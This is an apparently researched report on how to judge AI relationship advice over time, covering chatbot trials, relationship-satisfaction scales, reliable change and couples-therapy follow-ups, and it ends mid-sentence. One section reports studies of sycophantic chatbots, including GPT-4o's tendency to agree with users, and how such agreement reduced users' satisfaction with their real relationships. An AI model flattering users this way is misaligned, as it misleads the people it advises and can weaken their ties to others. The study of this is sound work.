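*Attrition*, the loss of participants before a follow-up, was high in this trial. Only 171 of the 254 participants answered the questionnaire after a week. The researchers sent the last questionnaire only to people who had completed the first session, and 173 replied. The two groups lost similar shares of people, which is reassuring, but their reasons for leaving may have differed, such as a broken app or boredom in one group and an upsetting conversation in the other. The participants also knew whether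 they had received help, and the trial did not compare the chatbot with a friend, a therapist or a writing exercise.

Getting over a breakup is also a narrower problem than deciding whether to break up. If the user in the example had left their partner on a chatbot's advice, a session like this might make January easier, but lower distress would not show that leaving had been the right decision.

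### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

None of these three trials compared a chatbot that agrees with people to one that doesn't, but Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did so over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with their group's version of GPT-4o, while the fourth group used no AI and answered only the first and last surveys. One version supported the user's views, one set out several perspectives without taking a side, and one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. GPT-4o tends to agree with users even without being told to, so the researchers used a second request to the model to remove approving phrases from the neutral version's replies.

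Participants chose from 16 topics that the researchers had designed so that the chatbot's approval might do harm. In many, the user was considering a possibly unwise step, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Participants rated the chatbot after each conversation. Those who used the sycophantic version consistently felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice than those who used either of the other versions.

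They were also less satisfied with their interactions with real people during the three weeks. Their average was 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, a small effect (d = 0.20). They spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did. This is the clearest case so far of a chatbot that did better on immediate ratings but worse on an important outcome outside the conversation.

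Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot made other people seem less understanding by comparison. With the neutral version, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. With the sycophantic version, the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but could not randomly assign how understood people felt, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself.

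The evidence for the drop in social satisfaction has weaknesses too. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure it, but only as an exploratory outcome, without committing to a main test. Three of their four main outcomes showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral versions: how understood participants felt by other people, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The fourth did differ. Participants usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version.

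The study also compared two chatbots with each other, so it does not show that people who used the agreeable one became less satisfied than they would have been with no AI, since the neutral one may have helped a little. The researchers measured satisfaction while people were still using the chatbots, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted a week after they stopped.

### Choosing agreement, without more blame

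In a separate experiment by the same team, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

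Raters in preference learning usually judge which answer is better, but these participants said which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to. Their reasons suggest that people could answer the two questions differently, and that a developer who wants to evaluate advice should at least ask about it directly.

In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested one possible explanation for the lower social satisfaction, that the chatbot turned people against their friends and partners by telling them they were in the right. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral version did, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

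This seems to conflict with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which approval made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because those experiments compared approval with condemnation rather than with a neutral answer. The questions also differed, since a person can feel blameless without thinking worse of the other person.

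Together, the experiments suggest that much of the change Cheng and colleagues measured may come from people being told they were wrong. An answer that raises the partner's point of view, as B does, might have more effect than one that is only impartial, but neither team tested such an answer over time.

Another of the team's experiments found more immediate effects. After discussing a problem with the sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to make a particular friend, relative or partner understand it (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were larger when the other person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner. However, the researchers did not check whether participants went on to have the conversation or how it went.

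### Asking other people for advice

If people feel they have already talked enough, they may stop asking friends what they think. This could be a loss for someone in a quarrel, because a friend may know the partner and can say that the story sounds one-sided. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, offers some evidence on this from a trial that tested only relationship advice.

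The study's participants talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days about assigned subjects, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. The relationships could be of any kind. One group's chatbot kept no information between sessions, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first day, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

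As the days passed, participants in all three groups found the chatbot more useful and competent, felt closer to it, and became more inclined to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. In the group without personalisation, comfort with asking a friend was 0.62 points lower than comfort with asking the chatbot, after adjusting for participants' answers before the study.

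Participants in that group and in the memory group also became less comfortable asking people for advice than they had been at the start, but the questionnaire group did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that draws on a stored profile feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, than one that remembers yesterday's conversation. This explanation is a guess, and the evidence that the groups differ is uneven. The questionnaire group was significantly more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation, but the difference for friends was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

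A more serious problem is that everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Five days of thinking about draining friendships and strained relationships might make anyone more reluctant to confide in people, even if they had written in a diary instead. The last survey also came straight after the fifth session, when the chatbot was fresh in everyone's mind. And people who feel less comfortable asking a friend may still ask just as often. Ibrahim and colleagues, who did measure time spent with other people, found no drop.

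### Longer studies of other uses

Researchers have run studies lasting months, but on related uses of AI rather than relationship advice. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) gave a random half of 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress free access to Mindsurf. This app combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question distressing thoughts and change unhelpful habits. The other half had to wait six months for access.

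Over those six months, access to the app improved mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations. Among women with access, 82% opened the app in the first week, but only 36% were still active after two months and fewer than 10% after six. The benefit lasted anyway, and women with access continued to use techniques the app had recommended, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines. The researchers also randomly assigned some of the women to six months of access and others to only three. The longer access raised total use by 39% but brought no further benefit.

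A developer who measured success by return visits would have judged this app a failure. People also return to an app because it agrees with them, so return visits can overstate or understate how well an app works. The developer could find out which only by checking how the users themselves were doing later.

The trial is also relevant to the concern that AI replaces human help. Women with access to the app were 35% more likely than women without it to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month. Angelucci and colleagues think the app made therapy either more useful or easier to start. An app built to teach coping skills may affect people differently from a general chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel.

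*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory, and they did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so other events in people's lives could explain either pattern. Because the results differed between the two measures, judging relationship advice by a single question a year later could mislead.

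### The missing partner

In all the trials of advice described here, the researchers heard only from the person who had talked to the chatbot. If that person reports better communication after two weeks, the researchers can't tell whether the partner agrees or has just given up arguing. Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recruited both partners in 36 couples for a randomized study, *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, but their chatbot used structured questions to help partners talk to each other about themselves rather than advising one of them in private.

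Searches turn up no study that follows people for several months after they ask AI for relationship advice, and none that includes their partners' accounts of how things went. Most of the existing evidence is about how people feel. Among the trials of advice, only the work on Amanda used a relationship satisfaction scale, and none reported how many couples separated.

The table shows each trial's early results beside its late ones. Early and late results agree if both would lead a developer to judge the chatbot the same way. The table includes the Mexican trial because of its length, though its subject is mental health.

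| Study | Length | Early measure | Late measure | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | Well-being just after the chat: slightly lower than in the hobby group | Well-being: no detectable difference | No, the early dip disappeared |
| Vowels and colleagues | 2 weeks | High ratings for Amanda; relationship satisfaction much like the writing group's | Relationship satisfaction: still no clear difference | On satisfaction, yes; the high ratings did not signal an advantage |
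| Menzel and colleagues | About 5 weeks | Distress after 7 days: chatbot ahead, d = 0.70 | Distress after about 36 days: chatbot ahead, d = 0.26 | On direction, but not on size |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Ratings after each session: sycophantic version ahead | Satisfaction with social interactions: sycophantic version behind, d = 0.20 | No, they pointed in opposite directions |
| *Tailored to you* | 5 days | Usefulness and closeness: rising in all groups | Comfort asking people for advice: lower in two of three groups | Unclear without a group that used no AI |
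| Angelucci and colleagues | 6 months | App use: high at first, then falling steeply | Mental health: about 0.3 standard deviations better | No, falling use hid a lasting benefit |

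## What counts as a good outcome for a relationship

Suppose a researcher follows up in spring with the user from the quarrel over the weekends and learns that the couple has separated. If the researcher counts couples who stay together, the advice failed. If the researcher measures the user's well-being, the advice may have worked. The former partner may have yet another view. Researchers need to define a good outcome before follow-up data can show which answer was better.

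### Scoring a relationship

Most researchers start by asking partners how satisfied they are. The Dyadic Adjustment Scale (DAS), which Graham Spanier published in 1976, has 32 questions in four parts. *Untangling Relational Ties*, a study of lesbian and gay couples, gives an example from each part. Partners report how much they agree on "aims, goals, and things believed important", whether they "engage in outside interests together", how often they have considered separating, and how their sex life is.

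The Couples Satisfaction Index (CSI), which Janette Funk and Ronald Rogge published in 2007, focuses more closely on satisfaction itself. The psychologist Andrew Christensen uses a four-question version with couples starting therapy. In his *Couple Questionnaire* (2009), each partner rates the overall happiness of the relationship from 0 ("extremely unhappy") to 6 ("perfect"), and rates how true it is that "I have a warm and comfortable relationship with my partner" from 0 to 5.

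| Scale | Questions | Range | Reliability | Usual line for distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 32 | 0–151 | 0.89–0.95 | Below 97 |
| CSI-16 | 16 | 0–81 | 0.97 | Below 51.5 |
| CSI-4 | 4 | 0–21 | 0.94 | Below 13.5 |

*Reliability* is how consistently a scale measures, with 1 as the maximum. The figures in the table show how well the answers to a scale's questions agree with one another. The DAS figures come from a trial with Swiss parents by Darwiche, Eira Nunes and colleagues (2026), *Post‐Therapy Trajectories Following Brief Systemic Couple Therapy for Parents*. The CSI figures come from *A randomized controlled trial of a 5‐year marriage checkup booster session* and from Christensen's scoring notes (2010).

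The same satisfaction score may not mean the same thing for everyone. *A Rasch Analysis of the Couples Satisfaction Index* (2026) tested the CSI-4 on 186 people in intercultural relationships and found that its questions worked differently depending on people's age group, gender identity and country. A developer with users all over the world therefore could not safely compare their raw scores.

### Telling change from measurement error

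A person's score can move although nothing in the relationship has changed, perhaps because they slept badly or misread a question. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a *reliable change index* (RC) to judge whether one person's change is larger than such errors would usually produce:

RC = (later score − earlier score) / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

Here SD is the standard deviation of scores before treatment and r is the scale's reliability. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, derives the formula from the typical error in one measurement, SD × √(1 − r), which shrinks as the scale becomes more reliable. A change is the difference between two measurements, each with its own error, so its typical error is √2 times as large. RC is the change divided by this larger error. If nothing has really changed and the errors follow a bell curve, RC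 will fall between −1.96 and +1.96 about 95% of the time.

With an SD of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, the bottom of the fraction is 15 × √0.2, or about 6.7. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 13, so measurement error alone is unlikely to produce a change of more than 13 points. A user who goes from 85 to 100 has an RC of 2.2 and has reliably improved. A user who goes from 85 to 95 has an RC of 1.5, which Blampied classes as indeterminate because the person may well have improved but the scale is too imprecise to show it.

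The threshold applies to individuals, for whom a three-point difference would mean very little. But with enough people, a researcher could be confident in a three-point difference between two groups, like the one between answers A and B in the earlier example, because individual errors largely cancel out in an average.

The threshold also depends on which reliability figure the researcher uses. The formula requires test–retest reliability, which compares the same people's scores on two occasions. If the researcher instead used the agreement between questions, and that figure were 0.96 in the example, the threshold would drop from 13 points to about 8, and more users would count as improved.

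A reliable gain can still leave a couple unhappy, so Jacobson and Truax also required the final score to be outside the distressed range. They applied both tests to 30 couples who had been through marital therapy. In this sample, a change on the DAS had to be about 10 points to count as reliable. One couple's score rose from 61 to 96.5, a reliable gain, but remained just below the usual cutoff of 97. Another couple's score rose from 91.5 to 101, which passed the cutoff, but the gain was half a point too small to count as reliable.

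Jacobson and Truax doubted the cutoff of 97. It lies roughly midway between the average for distressed couples (81.6) and the average for married people in general (115), but married people in general include some who are miserable, which lowers the cutoff. They preferred 105.2, two standard deviations above the distressed average. On the same scores, 15 of the 30 couples made a reliable gain and finished above 97, but only 10 counted as recovered with the cutoff at 105.2.

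### What each outcome misses

A satisfaction scale only applies to a current relationship, so researchers usually have no later score for couples who separate. Leaving these couples out distorts the average. Suppose 80 users score 100 on the DAS and 20 score 60, for an average of 92. If the 20 unhappy users leave their partners and nothing else changes, the average among the remaining users rises to 100. The advice would seem to have improved relationships by eight points, although no relationship got better. People dropping out of the study can cause the same problem. In the trial by Darwiche and colleagues, people who dropped out before the one-year follow-up had been less satisfied with their relationship right after therapy than those who stayed.

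Counting separations avoids this gap and is easy to do. But the count doesn't distinguish couples who stay together out of fear, or because neither can afford the rent alone, from couples who stay because they are happy. It also leaves out what the couple wanted. Separation may answer the question for people who enter therapy to find out whether their relationship has a future. Owen, Duncan and colleagues (2012), in *Initial relationship goal and couple therapy outcomes at post and six-month follow-up*, studied 249 couples in therapy. Six months after therapy, nine of the 115 couples who wanted to improve their relationship had separated, as had nine of the 16 couples in which both partners wanted to clarify whether the relationship had a future.

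Evaluators could measure progress on the user's own goal. However, a user may want to win the quarrel or make the partner jealous, and could succeed while the relationship gets worse. Goals also change, and someone who asks how to get an apology may be asking how to move out three months later.

Researchers can measure well-being whether or not the couple stays together. In *Methodological issues in marital therapy*, Whisman, Jacobson and colleagues argued that therapy researchers should assess each person's quality of life as well as the marriage. But, as in the large British trial, well-being also depends on work, health and money.

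A couple may stop quarrelling because one partner has become afraid of the other, so fewer quarrels don't necessarily mean the relationship has improved. Other couples seldom quarrel but are still unhappy. Trillingsgaard, Hansen and Fentz (2025), in *Comparing the OurRelationship Program and Bibliotherapy for Parents Experiencing Couple Distress*, describe busy parents who show little anger but have lost their sense of connection.

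Measuring safety requires separate questions about threats, injury and fear, because general well-being is a poor substitute. In *Satisfaction with the life of Polish women experiencing domestic violence*, 305 women who had experienced domestic violence averaged 13.8 on a life satisfaction scale, compared with 21.0 for other women. Yet 70 of the 305 had average or high scores, so follow-up questions about life satisfaction alone would not have identified them.

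Relationship advice also affects the couple's children. Darwiche and colleagues asked both parents to report separately on their child's difficulties and on how well they supported each other as parents. Parents can still answer these questions after a separation, so the measures can distinguish separated couples who cooperate from those who fight over the children. However, an unhappy parent may see more problems in a child than a teacher would.

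Finally, a researcher could ask whether the user regrets what they did. This lets the user weigh everything that matters to them, including things a questionnaire would miss. But to answer, the user has to compare their life with how it might have gone if they had acted differently.

### When leaving is the success

A researcher who measures success by whether couples stay together will record a failure when advice helps someone leave a violent partner. Training a chatbot on that measure would teach it to keep people in danger. Counting every break-up as a success would be no better, because most unhappy relationships are not violent and some recover.

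Researchers disagree about how many unhappy marriages recover. *Does Divorce Make People Happy?* (Waite et al., 2002) found that unhappily married Americans who divorced were no more likely to report emotional or psychological improvement than those who stayed. Almost eight in ten people who rated their marriage as very unhappy and did not divorce were happily married five years later.

Hawkins and Booth (2005), in *Unhappily Ever After*, replied that many of those people may only have been going through a bad period. They used four rounds of interviews with 1,150 people over 12 years, and counted people as unhappily married only if their marital happiness was below average in every round. These people were no better off than those who had divorced on any of five measures. They had lower life satisfaction, self-esteem and overall health than people who divorced and stayed single, and they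 were less happy than people who remarried. On average, the unhappily married were still "pretty happy" with the various aspects of their marriage, not extremely miserable.

The two findings are compatible, since one marriage can be very unhappy in one survey and later recover, while another stays mediocre for 12 years. But they are hard to turn into advice. Hawkins and Booth could identify which couples had stayed unhappy only after 12 years, and a user asking a chatbot for advice doesn't know whether their unhappiness will last. The eight-in-ten figure also doesn't show that those who left would have had the same chance of recovering, because couples whose marriages were already improving had less reason to divorce.

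*Women in Very Low Quality Marriages Gain Life Satisfaction Following Divorce* (Bourassa, Sbarra and Whisman, 2015) examined how bad a marriage had to be before leaving it was associated with a better life. The study compared 109 Americans who divorced or separated between two surveys about ten years apart with 1,583 who stayed married. In the first survey, participants described how much support and strain they experienced with their spouse. Women who left the worst marriages were later more satisfied with their lives than women who stayed in equally bad ones. About 15% of the divorced women had left marriages this bad. Another 65% had left better marriages and were less satisfied than women who had stayed in comparable ones. For men, the quality of the marriage made no detectable difference to later life satisfaction.

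Since 15% of the divorced women is only about ten people, the position of the line is very uncertain. The people who left may also have differed from those who stayed in ways that the survey missed. The economist Steven Levitt tried to avoid this problem by having undecided people toss a coin. Even so, the study is a good reason not to give break-ups a fixed value, because divorce went with a better life for some women and a worse one for others, depending on the marriage they had left.

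Trials of couples therapy offer little help with the most dangerous cases because researchers exclude them. In the Amanda trial, Trillingsgaard and colleagues advertised an online program to people who searched Google for phrases such as "fighting with my partner". They excluded couples whose conflicts had led to injury or fear, along with couples who were already breaking up. Under these and other criteria, 28 of the first 92 couples who completed the screening were eligible, whereas a chatbot also answers couples like the other 64.

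### How the answer changes with time

An evaluator can judge the same advice good at one follow-up and bad at another. In the invented case below, a mother asks a chatbot about a partner who shoves her and reads her messages, and she moves out two weeks later.

| Outcome | After one month | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship satisfaction | No score | No score, or a score for a new relationship |
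| Staying together | Failure | Failure |
| Her well-being | Probably worse, with a move and money worries | Probably better |
| Safety | Uncertain, since threats can increase when someone leaves | Better if the threats have stopped |
| Children | Probably upset by the move | Depends on contact and continuing conflict |
| Her goal | Failure if she had asked how to stop the quarrels | The same, though she may no longer want that goal |
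| Regret | Possibly strong | Probably weaker |

A researcher who stopped collecting data after a month would find little benefit to weigh against the harm. People deciding whether to leave can make a similar mistake when they predict how they will feel. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) use the term *impact bias* for the tendency to overestimate how strongly one will react to an event and for how long. Their examples include people who overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a break-up. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) describe a comparison in which people whose relationship had ended about two months earlier were significantly happier than people without that experience had predicted.

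That comparison involved different people, and those who had never been through a break-up may have differed in other ways from those who had. The bias also isn't universal. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) cites studies in which people predicted their feelings accurately or underestimated them. A chatbot therefore shouldn't assure a particular user that the pain will be milder than they fear.

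Recovery also differs between groups. *Dissolution of Non-cohabiting Relationships and Changes in Life Satisfaction and Mental Health* (2022) tracked people before and after a breakup with a partner they had not lived with. Women's life satisfaction fell at first, but from one year on it no longer differed from its earlier level. Men's initial fall was about twice as large, and their life satisfaction was still lower years later. A developer who followed up after one year might conclude that advice to leave does women no lasting harm but hurts men.

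People recover even after leaving a partner they should have stayed with. To judge the decision to leave, a researcher needs to know how people who stayed in similar relationships were doing at the same date.

### The partner who never saw the chat

The advice affects the user's partner, who didn't ask for it, and the user can't report reliably on how the partner feels. Green, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Victims Versus Perpetrators*, asked people to predict how they and their partner would feel after one wronged the other. Participants correctly predicted that they would be sadder after wronging their partner than after being wronged, but they wrongly expected their partner to be sadder after being wronged. If a user says months later that their partner "took it well", the researcher learns mainly what the user believes.

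Researchers can ask both people, but they must then decide how to combine the answers. Suppose a user rises from 50 to 60 on the CSI-16 while the partner falls from 60 to 45. The couple's average drops from 55 to 52.5 but stays above the distress cutoff of 51.5, even though one of the two scores below it each time. The marriage checkup trial classed a couple as distressed if at least one partner scored below the cutoff. That rule would class this couple as distressed both times, but it wouldn't show that the distress had moved from the user to the partner. Reporting the two scores separately would show both the distress and the change in who has it.

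Trillingsgaard and colleagues telephoned each partner separately and obtained written consent from both. A chatbot company can't do that after a private conversation without revealing that the user had asked for advice, which could put someone with a violent partner at serious risk. It would be safer to recruit couples in which both partners agree to take part before either one talks to the chatbot, but this would probably miss many of the relationships in which the partner's reaction matters most.

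Evaluators should count the partner's welfare differently from the partner's wishes. A partner who becomes depressed after a break-up has suffered a loss, and if the advice caused it by leading the user to send a needlessly cruel message, the advice was worse for that reason. But a justified break-up isn't a bad outcome just because the partner wanted to stay together.

### Who should set the standard

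Choosing an outcome partly means choosing whose view of the relationship counts. Jacobson and Truax noted that clients, clinicians and researchers all expect therapy to achieve something, but there was little consensus about what the standard should be.

One position is that the user's goals at the time should decide what counts as a good outcome, because it is the user's life and the user asked for the advice. This also protects users from a developer who thinks it knows better. But the relationship itself may have shaped those goals. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people often stay in dissatisfying or abusive relationships because they see few good alternatives. Someone who stays with an abusive partner may ask only how to avoid making that partner angry, and advice that achieved this would count as successful even if it left the user in danger.

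Users seem better informed when they judge a choice later, because they have seen what happened, but people also adapt to whatever happened. Suppose 100 users leave and 100 similar users stay, and a year later 85 in each group say they made the right choice. Each person may be sincere, but a researcher couldn't tell from the ratings which choice was better, and a chatbot that told everyone to leave would score as well as one that told everyone to stay. Users also can't report false beliefs they never discover. Later judgement is more useful for narrower questions that people answer differently, such as whether they would send the same message again.

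Asking both partners to judge the outcome corrects for the chatbot having been given only one side of the story. This suits advice on ending a quarrel, since a solution that only one partner likes is unlikely to last. It works badly for advice on whether to leave, which one person is entitled to decide alone. If one partner is abusive, it would also give the abuser a say in judging whether the advice was good.

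Outside experts can recognise danger that a user has come to see as normal, and their judgment doesn't depend on how the user feels that day. A developer's written principles for its chatbot are a version of this approach. But experts' judgments reflect the values of their time. A couples therapist writing in Psychotherapy Networker recalls growing up when people saw divorce as a moral failure, and assuming in graduate school in the early 1970s that the job was to help couples stay together if possible. Under a standard written by that generation, the therapist's clients who left bad marriages would have counted as failures.

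These objections are serious enough that no single party should set the whole standard. A fair study could record the user's goal before the advice, then measure the well-being of everyone who has agreed to take part, at several dates and at least once after a year. It should report safety separately, so that higher average satisfaction cannot make up for more people getting hurt. A break-up would then count for or against the advice only according to how it affected the people involved. Reasonable people would still weigh a user's relief against a partner's grief differently, and a study can publish both results without choosing a weighting. A developer who wants to train a model on the results has to choose one, because a reward model must give each answer a single number.

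## How couples-therapy trials follow couples for years

The longest trial of AI relationship advice ended after about five weeks, but researchers who test couples therapy have followed some couples for five years after the last session. Couples therapy differs from AI advice in that both partners usually meet a therapist together over several months. But in trials of either one, some couples will separate, some will stop answering, and some would have improved anyway.

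### One trial from start to finish

Andrew Christensen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Washington compared two therapies in a trial of 134 married couples and reported the results in 2004, 2006 and 2010. Nasir, Baucom and colleagues later tried to predict the trial's outcomes from recordings of the couples talking. Their 2017 paper, *Predicting couple therapy outcomes based on speech acoustic features*, gives the couples' average length of marriage as ten years.

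The researchers wanted couples with serious, lasting problems, so they checked for distress more than once before therapy began. Repeated checks screen out some couples who would soon have felt better without help. The researchers also excluded people with certain psychiatric conditions, such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

The researchers then divided the couples into moderately and severely distressed groups and randomly assigned the couples within each group to a therapy, so that neither therapy would get most of the severely distressed couples by chance. They assigned 68 couples to traditional behavioural couple therapy and 66 to integrative behavioural couple therapy.

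The traditional therapy teaches partners to do more of what the other values, communicate better and solve problems. The integrative version also helps them accept what is unlikely to change. Partners learn to express their pain without accusing each other and to discuss a conflict with some detachment, as something that happens to both of them. A traditional therapist might help the couple who quarrelled over the cancelled weekends agree on a rule for making and cancelling plans. An integrative therapist might first ask each partner what a cancelled weekend means to them.

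The same therapists delivered both therapies, so a difference in results could not be due simply to one group having better therapists. Other therapists observed sessions to check that each one followed the right manual (Perissutti and Barraca, 2013, *Integrative Behavioral Couple Therapy vs. Traditional Behavioral Couple Therapy*). Couples had up to 26 sessions over about eight months.

Husbands and wives each filled in satisfaction questionnaires about every three months during treatment and every six months for five years afterwards. They also discussed a problem on camera, with no therapist in the room, before therapy, after 26 weeks and after two years.

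The trial had 268 people, counting both partners, but they are not 268 independent cases because spouses' scores tend to rise and fall together. In *A randomized controlled trial of a 5‐year marriage checkup booster session*, partners' starting scores had correlations of 0.33 to 0.49. With a correlation of 0.4, the average score of 268 spouses is about as precise as the average for 268/1.4, or 191, unrelated people. Christensen and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that treats each person as part of a couple.

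They also analysed the couples by intention-to-treat, so a therapy could not look better just because its unhappiest couples dropped out. The two-year paper has follow-up data on 130 of the 134 couples, and the five-year paper gives the marital status of all 134.

### Following satisfaction with growth curves

A comparison of scores before and after therapy ignores everything in between. Christensen and colleagues instead fitted a *growth curve*, an equation that describes how a person's score changes over time. A simple version is

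score after t months = a + b·t + c·t² + error

Here a is the starting score, b is the rate of change at the start, and c describes how that rate changes over time. Each couple has its own values of a, b and c, and the model estimates whether their averages differ between the two therapies.

An invented example shows why the shape of improvement over time matters. Suppose couples in one therapy have gained 2.5t − 0.15t² points after t months, and couples in another have gained 1.3t points. After four months the first group is ahead, by 7.6 points to 5.2. After eight months both have gained 10.4 points, so a before-and-after comparison would find no difference. But by then the first group has almost stopped improving, while the second is still gaining 1.3 points a month.

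The real trial had a similar pattern. Couples in the traditional therapy improved faster at first and then levelled off, while couples in the integrative therapy improved more slowly but steadily. A researcher who stopped after three months would probably have preferred the traditional therapy.

An analysis of what the partners complained about suggests a reason. In the first half of therapy, the traditional approach reduced unwanted behaviour more, but in the second half, this behaviour increased again in both groups. Perissutti and Barraca report that acceptance of the behaviour rose more in the integrative therapy and did not later fall. The traditional couples may have been making an effort that was hard to keep up.

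After therapy ended, satisfaction in both groups fell and then began to rise again. Christensen and colleagues called this a hockey-stick pattern and modelled it as two straight lines joined at a turning point, which came sooner for the integrative couples. A single follow-up during the dip would have made it look as though the effects of both therapies were wearing off.

A growth curve can use every questionnaire a person returned, so someone who misses one stays in the analysis. But it assumes that the missing scores are roughly what the person's other answers would predict. That assumption fails if people stop answering because something has just gone badly wrong.

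### Following separations with survival analysis

Researchers need a different method to study separation because it happens at a particular time, and some couples leave the study before anyone knows whether they will separate. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed to study deaths, includes data from each couple for as long as researchers can observe them.

Suppose a study starts with 100 couples. In the first year 10 separate, and then 40 others stop answering. In the second year, 10 of the remaining 50 separate. The chance of staying together is 90/100 in the first year and 40/50 in the second, so an estimated 72% of couples stay together through both years (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) and 28% separate. A researcher who assumed that all 40 missing couples had stayed together would report 20%, and one who ignored them would report 20 out of 60, or 33%.

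The general formula multiplies one such fraction for every period in which a couple separates:

share still together at time t = product of (1 − d/n) for all periods up to t

In each period, d is the number of couples who separate and n is the number still under observation at the start. The estimate is correct only if the couples who leave the study separate at about the same rate as those who stay, which is doubtful because unhappier couples may be more likely to drop out.

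Christensen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by finding out the marital status of every couple. After five years, 17 of the integrative couples (25.7%) and 19 of the traditional couples (27.9%) had separated or divorced. That difference is too small to show which therapy led to fewer separations. With groups of this size, the true separation rate could have been anywhere from about 17 percentage points lower to about 13 points higher with the integrative therapy than with the traditional one.

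### How the ranking changed

The table shows the share of couples who had reliably improved or fully recovered, and the effect sizes the trial reported. The effect sizes measure the change in couples' satisfaction from before therapy, so they include any improvement that would have happened without it. Bradbury and Bodenmann (2020), in *Interventions for Couples*, and Perissutti and Barraca summarise most of these results.

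| Time | Measure | Traditional | Integrative | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of therapy | Improved or recovered | 59% | 71% | Not significant |
| End of therapy | Effect size (d) | 0.71 | 0.90 | Not significant |
| Two years later | Improved or recovered | 60% | 69% | Integrative significantly ahead |
| Five years later | Improved or recovered | 46% | 50% | Not significant |
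| Five years later | Effect size (d) | 0.92 | 1.03 | Not significant |

The integrative therapy was behind the traditional one early in treatment, ahead through the first two years of follow-up, and close to it again by five years, so whether it was an improvement depends on when the couples were assessed. Christensen and Jacobson developed the integrative therapy together, but Jacobson also co-wrote the manual for the traditional one, so the comparison was not simply between their therapy and a rival's.

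Between the end of therapy and the fifth year, the effect sizes rose but the share of couples who were doing better fell. This can happen because divorced couples count as failures in the percentages but are usually missing from the satisfaction scores used to calculate the effect sizes. Reporting only the effect sizes would suggest that the benefits of therapy kept growing.

Early results also predicted lasting deterioration better than lasting improvement. Five years after therapy, 87% of the couples who were worse off when it ended were still in that category, but only about half of those who had improved or recovered had kept their gains, according to Bradbury and Bodenmann.

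### When divorce rates diverged after four years

In an earlier trial, Douglas Snyder and Robert Wills compared behavioural therapy with *insight-oriented* therapy, which helps partners understand how feelings and expectations from earlier relationships affect the present one. The two therapies had similar results at the end of treatment and six months later. In 1991, Snyder, Wills and Grady-Fletcher reported that the results had diverged sharply by four years after treatment.

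By then, 10 of the 26 couples who had received behavioural therapy (38%) were divorced, compared with one of the 29 who had received insight-oriented therapy (3%). The groups are small, so these rates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of roughly 22% to 57% and 1% to 17%. But the ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Jacobson objected in the same journal that the labels were misleading, because the trial's behavioural therapy left out much of what good behavioural therapists did by then, while its insight-oriented therapy included techniques that they also used. Snyder and colleagues defended their trial in a reply. The dispute was about why the divorce rates differed. If Jacobson was right, the result supports a broader, more emotional style of therapy but doesn't show that insight into the past kept couples together.

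The finding still influenced the field. Perissutti and Barraca list it among the disappointing results that preceded the integrative therapy, along with a study in which about 30% of the couples who had recovered during behavioural therapy relapsed within two years. In Christensen's trial, 28% of the couples who received the traditional therapy had separated after five years, compared with 38% after four years in Snyder's. But the couples and the way therapists delivered the therapy differed between the trials, so we can't tell from those two figures whether the therapy had improved.

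Snyder, Mangrum and Wills (1993), in *Predicting Couples' Response to Marital Therapy*, examined which of the same 55 couples did badly at the end of treatment and, separately, at four years. Separating the two dates makes sense because a couple can be content at the end of therapy and divorce three years later for reasons no one measured when treatment ended.

### How much of the benefit lasts

In a 2003 meta-analysis, which comb
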